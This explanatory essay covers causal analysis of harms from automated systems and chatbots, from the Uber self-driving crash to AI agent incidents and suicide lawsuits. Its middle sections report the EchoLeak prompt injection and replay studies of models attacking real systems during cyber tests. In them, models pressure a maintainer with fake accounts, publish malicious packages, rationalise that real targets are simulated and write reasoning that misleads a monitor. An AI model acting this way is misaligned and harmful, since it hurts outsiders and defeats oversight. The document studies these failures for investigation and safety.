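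The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows what the board found about each party and what might have prevented the death. Some entries in the last column are inferences from the findings.

| Party | What went wrong | What might have prevented the death |
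|---|---|---|
| Operator | Distracted by a phone throughout the trip | Watching the road |
| Software | Never identified the pedestrian correctly or predicted their path | Better recognition, or emergency braking |
| Company | Poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators | Keeping the car's original collision warning and braking systems on |
| Pedestrian | Crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly impaired by drugs | Crossing elsewhere |
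| State of Arizona | Insufficient oversight of testing | Requiring a plan for inattentive operators |

The evidence for these counterfactuals is strongest for the operator. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The car was traveling at 45 mph and was about 370 feet from the pedestrian when its sensors detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop from that speed on a dry road in roughly 200 feet, so a person could have noticed the pedestrian somewhat later than the sensors did and still have stopped in time.

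The evidence that the software was a cause came from Uber, which told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The case against Arizona is the least certain, because the operator might still have looked at a phone even if the state had demanded a safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber, the pedestrian and the state as contributing factors. The but-for test does not justify that ranking, since keeping the car's original braking system on might also have saved the pedestrian. The board described prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have expected this, yet according to Fortune it had cut back to a single operator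 in each car less than five months before the crash.

The board did not list the software's mistake among the contributing factors. It reasoned that a system under development will make mistakes, and that the danger depends on what the company does to contain them. It therefore criticised Uber for managing the software's limits badly. The same reasoning applies to tests of AI agents, which developers run partly to find out how the agents fail.

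The NTSB also directed its six recommendations at organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. None went to operators, perhaps because telling people to pay attention does little to keep them attentive for hours.

### Why the board does not assign blame

Under federal regulations, the NTSB's investigations are fact-finding proceedings that have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. A separate law bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. The board can therefore name Arizona's weak oversight as a factor without showing that the state broke a legal duty. The ban also encourages candour, although lawyers can still collect much of the same evidence themselves.

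In Tempe, the legal outcome was much narrower than the causal findings. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Anyone who read only the court record might conclude that the operator's phone use was the only cause of the crash.

### Looking for causes in an AI agent

Uber's car had a person watching over it, at least in theory. AI agents often work for hours with nobody watching, so much of the explanation has to come from the agent itself. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

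- System factors are features that stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly.

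The term "cognitive" is used to separate failures that look alike from outside, and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. A database might give two collisions the same labels because the vehicles and injuries were similar, even though one car failed to detect that traffic was braking and the other misread a stop sign.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read the email, it might follow the instructions and send confidential data to the attacker without the user doing anything. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

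The system factors were two gaps in the scaffolding, which failed to catch the incoming malicious text and to stop confidential data from leaving. The contextual factors were the email and Copilot's access to the inbox. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden ones anyway, which would be an error of decision-making.

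Most of these factors pass the but-for test. A working filter on either side would have prevented the leak, and so would keeping Copilot out of the inbox. Microsoft could therefore block the attack without knowing why the model followed the attacker's instructions. To predict whether the model would follow a differently worded attack, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the history of changes to its defences. Microsoft's public notices included none of these.

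The three categories in Ezell and colleagues' framework have no obvious place for a decision like Uber's to use one operator instead of two. The aviation scheme they cite as a precedent has four levels, two of which cover organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Investigators can fill the gap in the framework with the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping.

### Running the incident again

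Investigators can replay an incident involving an AI agent by restoring the model to a recorded point, changing one thing and letting it continue. They can repeat this many times and compare how often the model goes wrong with and without the change. The NTSB could not run a comparable test by putting the same operator back in the same car without the phone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replays to study an incident in its own tests. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test runs. Claude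 Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The attempt failed. During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so one explanation was that it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

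To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task from just before the model submitted the code. They started from the summary of earlier work that lets a model continue a long task, and added to it up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

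Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16 pieces, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

If a simple mistake about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. The missing prohibition seems to have mattered much more. However, the correction may not have lasted. When the researchers repeated their question during the replays, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its arguments for this were poor. It often cited a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also use such files. All 15 types of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the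 maintainer was not real. The researchers suggest that the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

Investigators can also test different models in the same situation. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 invented scenarios, each with a hacking exercise and an outsider the model was not supposed to touch. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The situation alone therefore does not explain the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stresses that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, so the model alone does not explain the attack either.

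### Four break-ins with different causes

Anthropic had used replays a month earlier on the break-ins it found in its own test transcripts. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without the misconfiguration, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test for all of them. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents, and the results suggest that the models themselves also went wrong, in different ways.

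Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic changed what the model saw at that point and measured how often it still acted on the company's system.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
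| Registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. In the 23% of replays with the notice, the model mostly just read pages or data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library while stating that the library was simulated. In replays starting just before it committed to this plan, it acknowledged that the internet might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when given stronger evidence. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. A direct statement that it had reached a live host, not a replica, stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but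 in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Both research teams found that evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. The teams studied separate incidents but discussed their findings with each other, so their interpretations are not fully independent.

Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message restating which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Clearer instructions at the start of a task are therefore probably not a reliable fix.

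The third model, an unreleased research system, broke into other organisations' computers after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added instruction that let the model end the task if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. The lack of a way to end the task was therefore probably a contributing factor. The same may be true of the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times, but Anthropic has not replayed that incident.

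### What replays can miss

A model's output is partly random, so an incident is only one of the ways a run could have gone. The research system eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run made its judgement look more reliable than it was. The model never stopped when the company's name was fictional, so the real name was necessary but usually not enough to make it stop.

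Investigators need many replays to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something 5% of the time, 25 replays have about a 28% chance of missing it. Even a large number of replays gives only a probability for the original event. The notice forbidding access cut Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to 23%, so it would have prevented roughly two-thirds of such intrusions, but nobody can know whether the original intrusion was among them.

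The point at which a replay starts also affects how often the model misbehaves. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every one of AISI's replays with 16 additions, but it took any unsanctioned action in only nine of 43 original runs. The replays began when it was already about to submit the code, so they measure how hard the attack was to stop once under way rather than how likely the model was to start one. Anthropic also cautions that a replayed model may just be continuing the harmful behaviour already in its record.

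Replays also change the models' surroundings. Neither team could let the models attack real people again, so other AI systems generated the responses. AISI also had to edit the original summary because it misleadingly described real people as simulated, so even its replays with no additions differed from the incident.

The greatest difficulty is that a model may recognise a replay. The models in the incidents wrongly stated that the internet was simulated, but in a replay that statement is true. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's invented scenarios that its results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Recognition can bias the results in either direction. A model that concludes its victims are fake may attack more freely, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Newer Claude models attacked less than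 Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect such a test, so AISI could not attribute the improvement to better training.

Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not, including in 0.76% of the internal OpenAI traffic the paper cites. A developer who dismissed every attack in which the model said this would have dismissed the real ones too.

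A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these experiments. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have relied only on what the model wrote. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident out of context, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly judged about 1% to be real. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told its answers were private (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%).

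Misleading reasoning can fool monitoring systems as well as investigators. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Replaying the model also cannot show why AISI tested hacking skills on the open internet or why nobody noticed the fault in the environments Anthropic used. To learn why the people involved acted as they did, investigators need interviews and records of decisions, as they did in Tempe.

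### When several changes combine

An investigator can test contextual factors fairly easily by editing the record and running the model again. But testing a cause in the training may require training another model. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew the update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. In an explanation quoted by Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but hypothesized that together they had tipped the model into flattery.

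Testing the changes separately could miss the problem. Suppose three changes each add two points to a flattery score, and users are harmed when the score exceeds five. Any two changes together score only four, so every test of one or two changes passes, but all three together score six. Each change is then a but-for cause of the harm, because removing any one of them would have prevented it.

Now suppose users start to suffer above three points. Any two of the three changes are enough to cause the harm, so it still occurs if only one is removed, and none of them is a but-for cause. Wright's test still counts all three as causes, because each is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to cause the harm. An engineer who removed the changes one at a time, restoring each before trying the next, would wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause.

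Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the model, including one with no changes. Ten changes would take 1,024. Developers can instead test the complete update for the harm they fear, which can prevent a bad release even if it doesn't show which change caused the problem. They can also search the training record for the behaviour, but the search may be inconclusive. When Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found mild examples in about 2% to 3% of training episodes. The examples did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

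### Judging harm to a person

Causes are harder to establish when the harm is to someone's health. Drug safety assessors have long had to judge whether a medicine caused one patient's reaction, and have developed formal scales for doing so. In a 2008 review, Taofikat Agbabiaka and colleagues found 34 methods, none of them universally accepted.

Two methods for judging whether a drug caused a harm are especially common. In the method from the WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala, assessors use written criteria to choose a category, such as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, has ten questions with points for each answer. A total of nine or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, five to eight as a probable one, one to four as a possible one, and zero or less as a doubtful one.

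Suppose an assessor adapted the Naranjo scale to a person who became delusional while using a chatbot. The assessor would add one point for earlier reports of the same harm, two because the delusion began after the person started using the chatbot, and one because the person improved after they stopped. If something else, such as drug use, could have caused the delusion, the assessor would subtract one, for a total of three, or "possible". If nothing else could have, the assessor would add two, for a total of six, or "probable". The rating would therefore depend on whether the delusion could have had another cause, and an assessor can rarely tell that from a chat log.

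Structured questions help assessors agree. Claudio Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected drug reactions, first using only the usual definitions of the categories. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40. When they judged the same cases again using the structured questions of the Naranjo scale, agreement rose to 83% to 92% and kappa to 0.69 to 0.86. Agreement between different methods is lower. In 2014, Mahesh Belhekar and colleagues applied both the Naranjo scale and the Uppsala criteria to 913 reactions and found a kappa of 0.45 between the two.

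Assessors who agree can still be wrong, because following the same rules can lead them to the same mistake. The scales are not designed to produce exact probabilities, so "probable" should not be converted to a percentage in a court or a database.

Some of the best evidence that a drug caused a reaction comes from giving it to the patient again to see whether the reaction returns, but this is often too dangerous. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion, an investigator could safely replay the conversation to measure how often the model does so and whether a different version would challenge the delusion. The replay would not show how the person would have reacted to a more careful answer, so investigators would still have to judge whether it would have kept them well.

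## Attributing harm across a population

Investigators often cannot tell whether a chatbot caused one person's suicide or psychosis, because both have many other causes. They can still detect an effect by comparing rates across a large enough population. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 young adults who don't use a particular chatbot develop psychosis each year, compared with 15 in every 100,000 who do. If the two groups are alike in every other way, the chatbot accounts for about five of the 15 cases. Nobody can tell which five, because all 15 patients may have the same symptoms and similar chat logs.

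### How much of a harm one factor explains

The relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who are not exposed. In the example above it is 1.5. The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

For a relative risk of 1.5, this gives one third, or five of the 15 cases.

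The fractions for different factors can overlap. Suppose two factors, A and B, affect the yearly risk of a harm as follows (the figures are invented, and show cases per 100,000 people):

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 2 |
| With A | 3 | 8 |

Among people with both factors, removing A would lower the risk from 8 to 2, preventing 75% of cases. Removing B instead would lower it from 8 to 3, preventing 62.5%. The two shares add up to 137.5%.

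The shares of cases attributed to factors A and B can add up to more than 100% because some cases need both factors. In the simplest breakdown of the eight cases, one would happen anyway, two need only A, one needs only B, and four need both. Removing A would prevent six cases (75%) and removing B would prevent five (62.5%), but both totals include the same four cases. Removing both factors would prevent seven cases (87.5%).

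If A is a chatbot and B is drug use, a developer could correctly say that drugs account for 62.5% of these cases, but the chatbot could still account for more than 37.5% of them.

### When distressed people turn to chatbots

An attributable fraction depends on a comparison between exposed and unexposed people, which is confounded when something else raises both the chance of exposure and the chance of harm. Suppose a city has 10,000 lonely people, half of whom use a chatbot, and 90,000 other people, a tenth of whom use it. Each year, five in every 1,000 lonely people attempt suicide, compared with one in every 1,000 of the others, and the chatbot makes no difference to anyone. There would be 34 attempts among the 14,000 users and 106 among the 86,000 non-users, a relative risk of almost 2. Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would give the correct relative risk of 1, but researchers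 can do that only if they have measured loneliness.

Reverse causation is a related problem, in which the harm leads to the exposure. Someone who is becoming depressed may start talking to a chatbot because of the depression.

Surveys have trouble ruling out either explanation. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed survey responses from 20,847 people, collected in April and May 2025. At least moderate depression affected 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of it. If AI caused all of the unadjusted difference, it would account for about 19% of the depression among daily users but about 2% of all the depression in the sample, because only one person in ten used AI daily. Perlis and colleagues caution that their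 results are "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more.

Some evidence supports that reverse direction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study of young people, which found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Both directions could operate at once, with distress increasing use and use then deepening the distress.

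The purpose of use also matters. Among Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency* found no link between depressive symptoms and how often they used AI overall. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, as did those who used it for programming, and the link with programming was a little stronger. Students who program probably differ from other students in some way the survey did not measure, which would explain the link better than programming with AI causing depression. The same could be true of students who seek companionship.

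### Following the same people over time

Researchers can keep many differences between people from distorting their results by comparing each person with themselves at another time. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients with psychosis. Thirty used a chatbot heavily in the week before admission but not in a comparison week three months earlier, and ten used one heavily only in the comparison week. The other 60 behaved the same way in both weeks, so they add no information. Dividing 30 by 10 gives an estimated relative risk of admission of 3 just after heavy use.

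A case-crossover design compares a person's chatbot use in the week before a harm with the same person's use in an earlier week. If use was heavier in the week before the harm, genes, childhood and personality cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both weeks. A recent job loss could explain it, and so could the early stages of psychosis, which often keep people awake at night and give them more time to use a chatbot. The design would suit chatbots well because their logs record the time of every message. No published study seems to have used it to examine whether chatbots contribute to psychosis or suicide.

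Measuring people before and after they start using a chatbot gives much weaker evidence when there is no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Ash, the mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Every measure of daily functioning improved, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. But people tend to download such an app when they feel worst, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. Without a comparison group, the data cannot be used to separate that recovery from any effect of Ash. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company that makes Ash.

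For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the end was associated with lower well-being. The resulting indirect link between early use and later well-being was tiny, at no more than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers found no direct link.

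Zhang and colleagues think chatbots displace time with other people. However, they measured time with others in the same survey as later chatbot use and later well-being, so unhappiness could have led people both to see friends less and to talk to chatbots more. The 63% who dropped out may also have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

### Assigning people to use or avoid AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who is exposed, so the groups should be alike on average even in ways nobody measured. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the best trial of giving up AI, described in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day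 group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group saw more people in person. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

The loneliness result is only modest evidence. The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the other. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the results may not apply to people who treat it as a friend or therapist.

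Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the opposite change. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to one only once. By adjusting the model's internal calculations, they made five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions made people six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. The sessions were short compared with the hours a day that some people in reported cases spent with a chatbot.

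Other trials have mixed results or address different questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming than word games. A 2025 trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues compared text with voice, among other things, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that it had no group that avoided chatbots. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so this comparison is as vulnerable to confounding as a survey.

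Trials are also far too small to study suicide. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Even if chatbots doubled that rate, a trial would need to follow roughly 300,000 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot they believed was dangerous, although a trial could compare an existing chatbot with a safer version.

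### When a developer changes the model

A sudden change to a chatbot can act as a natural experiment, because it alters many people's exposure at once for reasons unrelated to their health. Suppose a developer replaces a model, and emergency visits for psychosis among its users fall from 30 to 20 per 100,000. Over the same period, visits fall from 30 to 27 per 100,000 among users of a rival chatbot that did not change. Visits in the first group would probably have fallen by about three per 100,000 without the replacement, so the replacement accounts for about seven of the ten.

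OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o created several possible natural experiments. The overly flattering update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, which may be too short to study illnesses that develop over weeks. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that it temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users because of the backlash. Users chose whether to return to the old model, so researchers would have to account for self-selection. Some users also seemed to grieve for GPT-4o, so its removal could itself have caused distress, and a rise in crises afterward would not prove that the model had been good for people.

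The existing studies of timing have no comparison group, and none measured whether illness became more common. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms in their 185 accounts most often began between April and September 2025, soon after the flattering update and the introduction of memory across chats, but they acknowledge that growing use could explain this. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional use of ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. For Character.AI, *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compared app reviews across versions but did not track individual users.

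No adequate study yet shows how much chatbots change the risk of suicide or psychosis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their suicide risk changed. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly to people in crisis, but not how many of those people were harmed as a result. Without a credible relative risk, nobody can calculate an attributable fraction for either outcome.

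### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He did not intend them as a checklist, and only one, that the cause must come before the effect, is strictly necessary. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots can cause or worsen psychosis and suicidal behaviour.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence so far |
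|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the relative risk large? | Unknown |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Weak |
| Specificity | Is the harm distinctive to this exposure? | Weak |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Mixed |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Weak |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Fairly good, but untested |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is already known? | Fair |
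| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | None for these harms |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Fair |

The case is strongest on plausibility. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose in *Characterizing the spiral* that chatbots amplify delusions by mirroring a user's language, producing endless personalised material and agreeing without checking beliefs against reality. The idea is also coherent with earlier knowledge and has an analogy, because psychiatrists have long known of a rare disorder in which one person takes on another's delusion. The analogy with social media gives less reason to expect large effects, since giving it up brought extremely modest benefits in the two trials that Perlis and colleagues cite.

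Timing is harder to judge. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from the media, in which harm appeared after anything from less than 48 hours to months of use. Psychosis often develops gradually before diagnosis, so a person may have been ill before the first conversation. Harm also doesn't clearly rise with the amount of use, even for depression. In the American survey, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day.

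Lack of specificity need not be strong evidence against a causal link, since smoking causes many diseases and most of them have other causes too. But a distinctive harm would make individual cases much easier to attribute. Mesothelioma, for example, is a cancer with few causes other than asbestos, so doctors can usually attribute a patient's case to asbestos with some confidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that reported cases of AI-associated psychosis often seem different from established chronic psychotic disorders. If clinicians who did not know which patients had used chatbots found the same difference, the evidence for a distinctive harm would be considerably stronger.

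### Doubled risk and "more likely than not"

In most civil cases, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A relative risk of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%, so some American courts use a more than doubled risk as the threshold for finding that an exposure probably caused a particular person's illness. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects.

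The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that the attributable fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused a given case. Suppose that over ten years 10 in every 1,000 non-users attempt suicide, compared with 15 in every 1,000 similar users of a chatbot. The relative risk is 1.5, so treating the attributable fraction as that probability would give only a 33% chance that the chatbot caused the attempt of a user who sues. But if the chatbot also brought forward the other ten attempts by several years, it contributed to all 15, and the count at the end of ten years would be the same.

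The shortcut also fails if a chatbot helps some people and harms others. It might prevent four of the original ten attempts and cause nine new ones, for a total of 15 again. It would then have caused 60% of the attempts, although the relative risk is still only 1.5. A relative risk below 2 therefore does not show that a chatbot probably had no part in a particular case. If confounding produced a relative risk above 2, as in the lonely city example, that
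 figure proves little.

Even a sound relative risk is an average across a population. In an individual case, a court can also consider the chat log, the person's history and what changed just before the crisis, any of which could make causation much more or less likely.

### What the families and OpenAI argue

Most of the main lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide are now before one court in San Francisco. Five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers leading the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October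 and expects them to join the group.

A separate federal case alleges that ChatGPT fed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions before he killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed overlap with the state cases and did not decide what caused the deaths. None of the ChatGPT cases seems to have reached a verdict. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several earlier suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old, so those cases did not produce a ruling on causation either.

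The first of the ChatGPT suits is about Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at 16. His family argues that ChatGPT became his confidant and that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations. The complaint says OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI replied that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". It said that Raine had described suicidal thoughts that predated his use of ChatGPT by several years, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his misuse of the product, Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

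Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more believable that Raine would have died anyway, but they do not rule out ChatGPT as a cause. His death could be like the four cases in eight that needed both A and B. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but does not have to be the only cause. The referrals are better evidence of what OpenAI did to prevent harm than of whether it succeeded. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it.

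The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, blames ChatGPT for his death and cites the absence of other causes as evidence. Tech Justice Law says he had no history of mental health problems, that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, and that ChatGPT convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The chat log may be strong evidence of what influenced his thinking, but the lack of a known illness is weaker evidence, because in 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 54% of people who had died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

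Juries may be willing to decide such questions before the science is settled. Researchers still disagree about how much social media affects young people's mental health, but in March 2026 state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

Better studies of giving up AI would only partly help a jury in the ChatGPT cases. Several of the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). For that claim, the relevant question is how the same person would have fared with a safer chatbot, not without one. Comparing GPT-4o users with similar users of its replacement would come much closer to answering that question, but researchers would need OpenAI's records of who used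 which model and when.

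## What outside monitors need to see

Outside monitors (regulators, evaluators, researchers and investigators who do not work for the developer) can often manage with far less data than the developer holds. For example, to compare GPT-4o users with users of its replacement, researchers would need only a table from OpenAI listing a code for each account, the model it used and the dates. They would also have to link the codes to health records, but they would not have to read any conversations. A narrow request is also harder to refuse on grounds of privacy or trade secrecy.

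### Matching the data to the task

| Task | Least data needed |
|---|---|
| Calculate a rate | Total incidents and total exposure, for the same period, model version and case definition |
| Estimate prevalence | A random sample of conversations or summaries, or a classifier's count with its error rates |
| Find the causes of one incident | The full log of that incident and the exact version of each part of the system |
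| Replay an incident | The same log and versions, plus a way to run the model |

Outsiders often lack even those of these items that are easiest to provide. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage. OpenAI has not published the error rates behind its estimate of how many users have suicidal intent, although publishing them would reveal nothing about any user.

Totals reveal the least about individuals, but a monitor has to trust whoever added them up. The monitor can check them by reading a random sample of the logs. Suppose a developer states that none of its million agent runs reached an outside system without permission. If a monitor reads 3,000 runs chosen at random and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. There could still be almost 1,000 violations among the million runs. Sampling is therefore a good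 way to check how common violations are, but ruling out rare incidents requires searching all the logs.

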